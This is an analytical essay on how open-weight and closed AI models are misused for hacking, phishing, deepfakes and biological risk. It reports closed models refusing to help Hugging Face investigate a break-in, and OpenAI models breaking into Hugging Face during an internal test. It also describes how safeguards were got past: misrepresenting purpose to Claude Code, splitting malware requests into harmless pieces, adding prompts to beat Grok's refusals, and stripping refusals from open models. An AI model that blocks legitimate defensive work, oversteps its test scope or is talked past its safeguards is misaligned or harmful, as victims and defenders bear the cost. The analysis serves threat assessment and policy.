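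*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes more capable attackers. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The group misrepresented the purpose of the work to Claude Code and used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. A state group has its own hackers, so Claude Code mainly saved it labour.

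Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing and banning the accounts and warning victims. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets. Claude had hindered the attackers by making up login details that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's report because the company published no technical traces that others could check.

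OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes smaller gains. Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to refine malware, and Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing emails with it. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the malware writers asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that its models had made attackers faster without giving them new abilities. The phishing group was also considering an open model, DeepSeek, and asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with it.

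Google's threat intelligence team reported in November 2025 that an Iranian state group had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. The group lost its account, and Google used the information to disrupt the wider campaign. Asking a model on its own machine would not have exposed the group in this way.

In the ransomware and North Korean cases, a closed product seems to have replaced skill that the user lacked. The reports can't establish how much it helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have done with an open model. But AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that open models were six to ten months behind closed ones through most of 2025, so the extortionist's best open alternative that summer was about as good as closed models from late 2024, before Claude Code existed. The closed product therefore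 probably helped a good deal. However, a company can report only on its own users, so the number of published cases doesn't show how often attackers run models privately.

### Phishing pages

Building a phishing page takes far less skill than breaking into a network. Lovable, a website builder, turns a written description into a working site and hosts it. Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, reported in August 2025 that it had found tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links each month since February. One phishing campaign reached more than 5,000 organisations. Proofpoint's own figures count links and recipients, not people who lost a password. Lovable removed a cluster of hundreds of phishing sites and began checking new projects and scanning published ones daily.

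Okta, which sells sign-in software, found in July 2025 that criminals had used v0, Vercel's AI tool for building websites, to copy the sign-in pages of real businesses. Vercel blocked the sites. Okta also found public instructions for building copies of v0 that Vercel could not block.

Open models can write pages like these too. The closed products' advantage is that they also put the page online, on a domain that many legitimate businesses use, while someone who downloads a model still has to find a host. But criminals could already rent phishing kits with ready-made pages, and some of the Lovable sites did little more than lead victims to such a kit. These products are therefore probably most useful to beginners who would not have known where to rent one.

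### Chatbots for criminals

Criminals who want to avoid both ChatGPT's refusals and the work of setting up a model can pay for a ready-made chatbot. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 and reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later services with the same name. One ran on Mistral's open model Mixtral. The other passed its customers' requests to xAI's closed model Grok, with added instructions meant to overcome Grok's refusals.

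Sellers don't always admit to reselling a closed model. Xanthorox's seller advertised it as a custom-built AI for hacking, but Google reported in February 2026 that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. A service like that stops working if the provider notices and cuts it off, unless the seller can switch to another model. The Mixtral service can't be cut off this way, but its seller has to pay for machines. Some sellers chose closed models anyway, which suggests that better answers, or avoiding the cost of hardware, were worth the risk of a ban.

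Better open models give cybercriminals less reason to use hosted assistants. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicted in mid-2026 that a black market would form for access to strong open models, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. He noted that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Most people who want to make a fake nude can't afford that hardware, but an extortion gang that demands half a million dollars from a single victim can.

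Fewer documented attacks have used open models than closed ones. Google's November 2025 report describes malware that Russian military hackers used in Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen, Alibaba's open coding model, for commands to collect a victim's files. It used a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers rather than one the hackers ran themselves, so a company could have cut off access, much as with a closed model.

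Other evidence shows interest in models without refusals more than harm from them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story, reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models from which users have removed the refusals by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Nobody knows how many of these models have helped anyone commit a crime. When someone on a cybercrime forum wanted AI help with scam calls, another user recommended a program that removes refusals.

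### How long a lead do closed models have?

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically trained beginners to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

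The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company. In one simulation, a model had to take over a network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders, so these scores don't measure how a model would do against a company that was actively defending itself.

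Open models were cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. For an attack that works only occasionally, a criminal might do better with many cheap attempts than with a few good ones. The low price doesn't help if the model can't do the job at all, and V4-Pro did much worse than GLM-5.2 on the network. AISI also found that safeguards hardly slowed its tests of open models.

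The ranking of open models changed quickly. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on a test of building attacks from known security flaws. In August Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on practice hacking tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks.

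GLM-5.3 had more difficulty with longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. A model's ability to find a flaw is therefore a poor guide to whether it can carry out a whole attack.

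Meanwhile, closed models improved greatly. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

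AISI got this result with the safeguards off, so it measures what OpenAI's models can do. A criminal with a ChatGPT account has to get the same work past filters and monitoring. Safeguards might matter more for a long attack than for a single question. In the newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive argues that someone might trick a closed model into one forbidden answer, but would find it much harder to hide an entire network takeover from the provider. The Chinese espionage campaign is a partial counterexample, since the attackers had broken into several organisations before Anthropic stopped them. But Anthropic did notice them, a risk they would not have faced with a model on their own servers.

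GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. If the gap of four to seven months holds, an open model should match it between about January and April 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps closed models had made that spring. The jump to Astra is another reason to doubt this forecast.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Anthropic argued in September 2026 that dangerous open models had arrived. It considered its own Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building such attacks, but that Z.ai released it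 without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

The comparison of safeguards is less informative than it looks. Anthropic chose the techniques and was testing its own product, and its 2025 reports show that determined attackers have got past Claude's safeguards. A low bypass rate for GLM-5.3 would not have been very reassuring either, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to comply. The claim about ability is more important, and it has independent support. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model. But Barry estimates that open models lag closed ones by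 six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released them under a licence that lets people modify them freely. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. A Beijing-based researcher told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. The delay gave defenders a short head start, but the screening doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

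Supporters of open models reply that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of much change. He argued that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but not a new level of danger.

A rush of serious security flaws followed, which commentators called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which companies have to change how they work with software. He also described a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. He noted that a criminal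 would still have to get people to visit the page.

October's events don't settle the argument for either side. Many of the flaws became public because defenders were looking for them, so a rise in disclosures may mean software is getting safer. No one has shown what share of the attacks involved GLM-5.3, a closed model, or no AI at all. A quiet first month is also weak evidence, because criminal groups need time to set up a model and victims often discover break-ins long afterwards.

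Another reply is that closed models' refusals hurt defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used the open GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, cites the incident as evidence against keeping AI inside a few companies, since the break-in did not involve open weights. When a safeguard blocks a victim's investigation as if it were an attack, that harm has to be weighed against the attacks the safeguard prevents.

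Critics also accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. More than 50 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, backed a letter in July against broad limits on open models. OpenAI later added its support, but Anthropic did not sign, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. Open models compete with Anthropic's at lower prices. In AISI's tests, the same tasks cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Opus 4.6. Some of the letter's backers have commercial reasons too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people need to run open models.

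Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the accusation in July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That requirement would still suit Anthropic, which already runs such tests, so the conflict of interest remains. But people without Anthropic's stake have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3. The software blogger jyn had warned about cheap open models before Anthropic's post appeared, and later noted the company's financial motive but agreed with the company.

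### What an attacker gains and gives up

A closed product gives an attacker the newest capabilities and working tools, with no setup. But the attacker leaves records with a company that can refuse requests, close the account and warn victims.

A closed model gives criminals an advantage in ability only until an open model catches up. Suppose a closed model released in January can carry out an attack that no earlier model could, and an open model can do the same in June. A gang that loses its account on the closed product after a month has the new ability only for that month. If it keeps opening new accounts, its advantage over using open models lasts at most five months. From June, it can use the open model for as long as the attack still works.

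That last condition matters because new abilities are most dangerous before defenders adapt. By June, companies may have used the closed model to find and fix the flaws the attack depends on. If so, most of the harm will have come through the closed product in the first five months. Otherwise, the open model will do more harm over the following years. Small organisations that rarely update their software are likely to stay exposed.

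The attacker's skill also matters. The mtslive post argues that Mythos would be much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but that the difference would be smaller for a state with hundreds of expert hackers, who can make up for a weaker model. Beginners therefore gain most from closed products, which are more capable and need no setup. For phishing and simple malware, H(closed) may well exceed H(open) among beginners when providers' checks are lax, though rented kits and criminal chatbots reduce the difference. Skilled groups can set up open models and have the most to lose from a provider's logs. For them, open weights probably add more harm once they are good enough for the job, which now takes months rather than years for most hacking tasks.

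## Does ease of use matter when the harm needs expert knowledge?

Making a biological weapon takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so a model that is easier to set up and use might make no difference. Studies by RAND and OpenAI in early 2024 found that access to a model gave no significant advantage over the internet alone, but they tested planning and finding information rather than laboratory work. Two trials published in February 2026 used stronger models, and one had novices do laboratory work.

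### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit research group. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies add to catch dangerous requests.

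Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, then worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, for up to 156 hours. Nobody taught them the techniques. The tasks followed the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

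| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the trial's main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so. These numbers are small, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

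A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, and a very large benefit is unlikely. For comparison, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* doubled their estimate of the chance that people cause a disease outbreak if a future trial were to show a fivefold improvement.

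Some of the trial's evidence suggests that the interface limited what participants could do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues think novices might need interfaces that guide their questions or demonstrate physical techniques.

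But the models also gave bad advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with RAND to review the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the advice was frequently incorrect, though 2026 models do better. In the DNA task, people with AI asked for their materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, and an easier interface would not have corrected the advice they got.

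### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks and longer problems, and each had AI either throughout or not at all. Participants could always search the internet, and those working with AI could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

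Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The two groups scored about the same on the eighth, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

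Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the study had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not use AI. The written results depend heavily on ten people. Some of them may have been unusually good at using models, since some participants in the study had tested language models before.

Safeguards seem to have hindered few participants. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and a virology test question may look less suspicious than a request from someone building a weapon. The choice of model also mattered. In an April 2026 review of scores on one of the same tests, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions. Only 11% of Zhang and colleagues' participants used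 that model, and they could switch to another.

Both trials compared AI with internet search, and the main models in both were closed. Neither trial compared closed models with open ones, or a polished product with a raw model. The trials therefore estimate how much AI helps novices, but not how much of that help depends on whether the weights are closed or open.

### Getting the answer out of a model

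In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models, which may be a clue about how much interfaces matter. On a test of laboratory methods in molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%.

Bean and co-authors found the same problem in a larger experiment, which gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), language models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that these people did no better than a control group without AI.

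The difference arose in the conversation between the person and the model. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or fail to recognise the right answer among several suggestions. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is closed, and Llama 3 and Command R+, which are open-weight, so the problem isn't limited to either kind. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

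A product that asks for missing details could reduce this difficulty somewhat. If it closed half the gap, Bean's participants would have identified the right condition about 65% of the time. Closing half the gap on the molecular biology test would have raised the novices' score from 25% to 37%, above the experts' score. This is the best argument that convenience could matter even for expert work, but it applies only to getting good advice, which a person still has to carry out.

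People can also build better interfaces around open-weight models. In an account of the laboratory trial published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI, one of the trial's co-authors notes that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A closed product's interface may therefore give its users only a temporary advantage.

A growing number of companies also offer specialised biological design software through websites or APIs while keeping the weights private, according to NTI (2026), which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models, and that AI agents let experts test many more designs. A closed assistant could therefore make an open specialist model more dangerous, much as closed chatbots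 helped some offenders set up open image generators.

### Open and closed models in a terrorism test

One test did include open models, closed models and open models without their safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to counter terrorists' use of the internet, ran the first version of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. It put questions to 23 open models and four closed ones, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on its list. Each was a single text request, with no follow-up or attempt to get round a refusal.

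Graders recorded whether a model refused, helped, or helped after giving a warning. They also assessed whether the answer went beyond what a competent person could have found by searching the web in a similar amount of time. The second measure matters because a model may agree to help and then give useless advice.

Models refused outright 57% of the time and gave a warning followed by the content another 15% of the time. About a third of all answers offered real help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen models gave at least one such answer about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives, and nine gave technically accurate practical instructions, including some for making explosives. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted a harmful aim, but with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

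The two safest models were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind, so the ranking didn't divide neatly into open and closed models. But two open models that other people had altered to remove refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3's good result therefore applies only to the version its developer released. Nobody can alter Claude this way without its weights.

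Most of the harmful answers came from the 25 models that weren't altered. If every model received the same number of questions, the two altered models gave at most about 185 of the roughly 800 answers that offered real help, and more than a quarter of the other models' answers offered it too.

The benchmark covers only four closed models, so it is a poor guide to closed models in general. It also asks each question only once, which makes models look safer than they are if their safeguards fail when a user persists. Grading an answer against a web search doesn't show whether a person would have succeeded with it, and the laboratory trial found a wide gap between how well models answered and how well people did with their help.

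### OpenAI's worst-case tests

When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure what a determined attacker could do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They made a version that almost never refused requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

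The biology version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, though the two scored about the same on SecureBio's. It generally beat other open models, and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. The hacking version improved little, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

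OpenAI judged a model's danger against a level it called "High", at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the specially trained model did not reach that level. METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

We can infer little from those results about the open models of late 2026. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. The newer version scored 52% on a test of practical virology, higher than any expert who had taken it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts averaged 22% on the same test, and novices using AI averaged 28%. If open models trail closed ones in biology by the same few months as in general ability, the best of them may already have reached GPT-5.5's level.

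No one has published a worst-case biology test of a leading 2026 open model, so that estimate can't be checked against one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one of the strongest open models of the summer, but only its hacking ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

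Developers might make open models safer by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones like offensive text. OpenAI cut some biology data by about half for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as a similar closed model trained without that cut, so removing half the material may not be enough.

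### A few determined people

The attacker in a worst-case test has millions of dollars and can retrain a model, while the attacker in a novice trial has never worked in a laboratory. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) argues that developers should state before a test what money, time, skills and organisation they assume an attacker has. Those assumptions largely determine whether ease of use matters.

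In the earlier example of harmful images, convenience mattered because only 2% of the people with intent could run open weights. People capable of making a biological weapon are unlikely to be stopped by the difficulty of running a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people in the world have the will, skill and resources to succeed if they get good advice. Installing a model is easy compared with the rest of the project, so 18 of them can run an open one. All 20 can use the closed product, and both give equally good advice. The closed product then adds more harm than the open model only if its safeguards stop fewer than two of the 20, or 10%. In the image example, the closed product added more harm unless it blocked about 91% of attempts.

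Ease of use matters more if it makes more people capable of causing the harm. Suppose a product guides its users so well that 40 people could succeed instead of 20, and nobody has built a comparable interface for open weights. The product then adds more harm unless its safeguards stop at least 22 of the 40, or 55%. The 20 additional people would also have the most need for detailed practical help, which safeguards are designed to withhold. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually gave only general guidance on dangerous topics, and SecureBio judged that this probably limits the model's value to novices. However, SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past those limits, and some refusals still contained useful information.

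How many capable attackers a product could add depends on how much hands-on skill the easiest attacks require. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the control group learned to grow human cells without AI, but only about 7% completed all three core tasks. Inexperience therefore stopped most people in the trial, although they had only eight weeks.

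SecureBio thought GPT-5.5's general guidance might still help experienced biologists choose research directions and find obstacles. Their questions can look like ordinary science, so a closed product could help them without its filters failing. They benefit more from the better model than from the easier interface, and the model's advantage lasts only until open models catch up. The laboratory trial tested novices, and METR calls for studies of experts.

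Open weights matter most to people who would otherwise run into refusals or attract attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious people are a concern. When the harm could be a mass-casualty attack, a few such people can matter more than millions who never try. The advantage may also last longer than in hacking, because a company can fix a software flaw within days, while sound laboratory advice remains useful for years. METR points out that a company can tighten a closed model's safeguards after a worrying trial, but can't do so for weights that people have already downloaded.

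For biological weapons, H(open) probably exceeds H(closed) once an open model gives good enough advice, unless closed products have weak safeguards and greatly enlarge the group of capable people. Someone planning an attack that needs little expertise, however, may never look beyond the chatbot already on their phone. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of those people would have gone ahead without AI. But for simple attacks, as for undressing apps, a product's reach and the strength of its safeguards may matter more than whether its weights are public.

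## Do hosted products only look worse because their misuse is visible?

Tech Against Terrorism could count only the plots in which somebody discovered that the plotter had used AI. Nearly every count of AI misuse has this limit, and such counts probably miss more misuse of open-weight models than of hosted products. The provider of a hosted product usually has a record of what people do with it. When someone runs a model at home, its developer can't see the requests, so the evidence about private use is mostly anecdotal, as Michigan Public notes. Hosted products could therefore look worse than open-weight models without causing more harm.

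### How visibility can reverse a ranking

People can attribute a fake to a particular tool only if they notice it, realise that AI made it and work out which tool was used. Hosted products make all of this easier. The @Grok account posted its pictures publicly under its own name. Logos and watermarks identified videos from Sora and Veo, and Anthropic and OpenAI search their own logs and publish some of the cases they find. An open model run at home may leave no watermark or log.

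As an invented example, suppose people make 1,000 harmful fakes in a month with a hosted product and 3,000 with open models at home. Other people notice 80% of the product's fakes and trace 75% of those to the product, so they attribute 600 to it. They notice only 20% of the fakes made at home and trace 25% of those to an open model, so they attribute 150 to open models. The product would appear to account for four times as many fakes as open models, even though people made three times as many with open models.

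Researchers could correct the counts if they knew what share of each kind of misuse came to light. If 600 known cases were 60% of a hosted product's misuse, and 150 were 5% of the misuse of privately run open-weight models, the totals would be 1,000 and 3,000. But nobody knows the share for private use. At 15%, the two totals would be equal, and at 30%, the hosted product really would have more misuse.

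Sometimes misuse of open-weight models is easier to see than misuse of hosted products. Anyone can count the celebrity models on Civitai or read requests on 4chan, but outsiders can't see what people ask Grok for in private chats. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies may keep information about misuse to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says embarrassment and fear of further harm make people and institutions reluctant to report AI-enabled fraud or abuse, whichever kind of model the offender used.

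Hidden misuse may also be more or less harmful than the misuse that comes to light. A fake that its maker never shares probably does less harm than one a whole school sees. But someone who quietly pays an extortionist may suffer more than a victim whose case reaches the news.

Comparing a product with itself over time avoids much of this problem. The @Grok account's output was public both before and after 31 December 2025, so better visibility can't explain why it posted 14 times as many images in the second period. The problem remains in comparisons with open models, because nobody knows how many images people made with them privately.

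### Worse in total, per user or per image?

Even complete counts would not settle which tool is worse, because the answer depends on what they are divided by. Here are three invented tools that make images:

| | Users | Images | Harmful images | Harmful images per user | Share of images that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | 10 million | 200 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
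| Open model run at home | 10,000 | 20 million | 40,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Undressing app | 50,000 | 75,000 | 60,000 | 1.2 | 80% |

The chatbot has the most misuse in total, the model run at home has the most per user, and the undressing app has the most per image. The total matters most for reducing the number of victims. The rate per image is more useful for deciding whether a tool has any legitimate purpose, and the rate per user for deciding how closely to watch its users. None of these figures measures how much harm a tool adds, because some of the chatbot's misusers might have made the same images with another tool.

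Figures on actual misuse are mostly missing. Grok's public account is an exception, because researchers could count both its sexualized images and its total images. For undressing apps, the published figures mostly count visitors and downloads. The Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, but that doesn't show how many people used them to undress anyone. For models that people run at home, nobody has a count of users, images or harmful images.

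Incident counts for self-driving cars can show a different trend once they are divided by miles driven. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision and the total miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, had gathered from the press. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123, so one explained about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The number of press-reported incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, although that decline could be due to chance.

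Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents, but deepfakes have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. Instead, they used the number of stars that programmers had given eight open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars may roughly indicate interest in open tools, but they leave out everyone who made a deepfake with a closed product. If a product like Grok caused a rise in incidents, the calculation could therefore make open tools look more dangerous per user.

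### What the incident databases record

In an early attempt to describe misuse from press reports, Marchal and colleagues at Google collected 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used the tools' existing capabilities instead of attacking the AI systems themselves, and most cases took little technical skill. The most common tactics involved imitating people, and the most common goal, in 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion.

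This fits the argument that easy tools attract misuse, but it doesn't separate open models from closed ones, since an undressing app built on open weights is also easy to use. The researchers' search may have slightly over-represented closed products because, alongside general terms such as "deepfake", it used the names of seven closed models or products and only three open ones.

Press reports are especially likely to miss misuse that offenders hide. Child sexual abuse material appears only about ten times in the study's count of tactics. The IWF, which searches for it, found about 7,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024. One press case may involve many images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a ranking based on press reports would make this abuse look rare.

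Later studies cover more incidents but still don't compare open and closed models. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents and recorded the harm, its cause, who suffered it and whether the AI produced text, images, audio or video, but not which tool was used. They warn that their sample probably isn't representative of real harms, partly because the databases they used list single events and miss damage that builds up slowly.

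*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined who had developed and deployed the AI in 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Large technology companies had developed or deployed it in 35% of them. That figure isn't closed products' share of misuse, because the paper's list of large companies includes Meta and Alibaba, which have released open models, and the incidents include 41 Tesla crashes, which aren't misuse.

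Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of the incidents, or about 90, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. The tool is therefore often unknown for deepfakes, one of the areas where the comparison matters most. For example, the AI Incident Database's *unknown image generator developers* page includes a case in which students at a Louisiana middle school circulated fake nudes of a classmate. The entry doesn't identify the developer, so a researcher can't tell whether the students used a closed product or an app built on open weights.

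The largest of these studies has a similar gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and identified the organisations that had provided or deployed each system. To study whether companies warn investors about such harms, they then narrowed the sample to 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A fake from an unidentified tool can't enter that smaller sample. The study also doesn't count private individuals as deployers, so misuse by someone running a model at home would be linked to an organisation only if somebody identified the model's developer.

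Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. That figure covers only their filings to the commission, not the threat reports that AI companies publish. But it suggests that most of what the public learns about AI harm comes from journalists, victims and researchers, and the databases miss what these sources miss. Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language press reports and that a handful of people submitted hundreds of them. MIT's *incident overview* sorts the same reports with a language model, but this can't restore details that nobody recorded.

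### Did the misuse stop or move?

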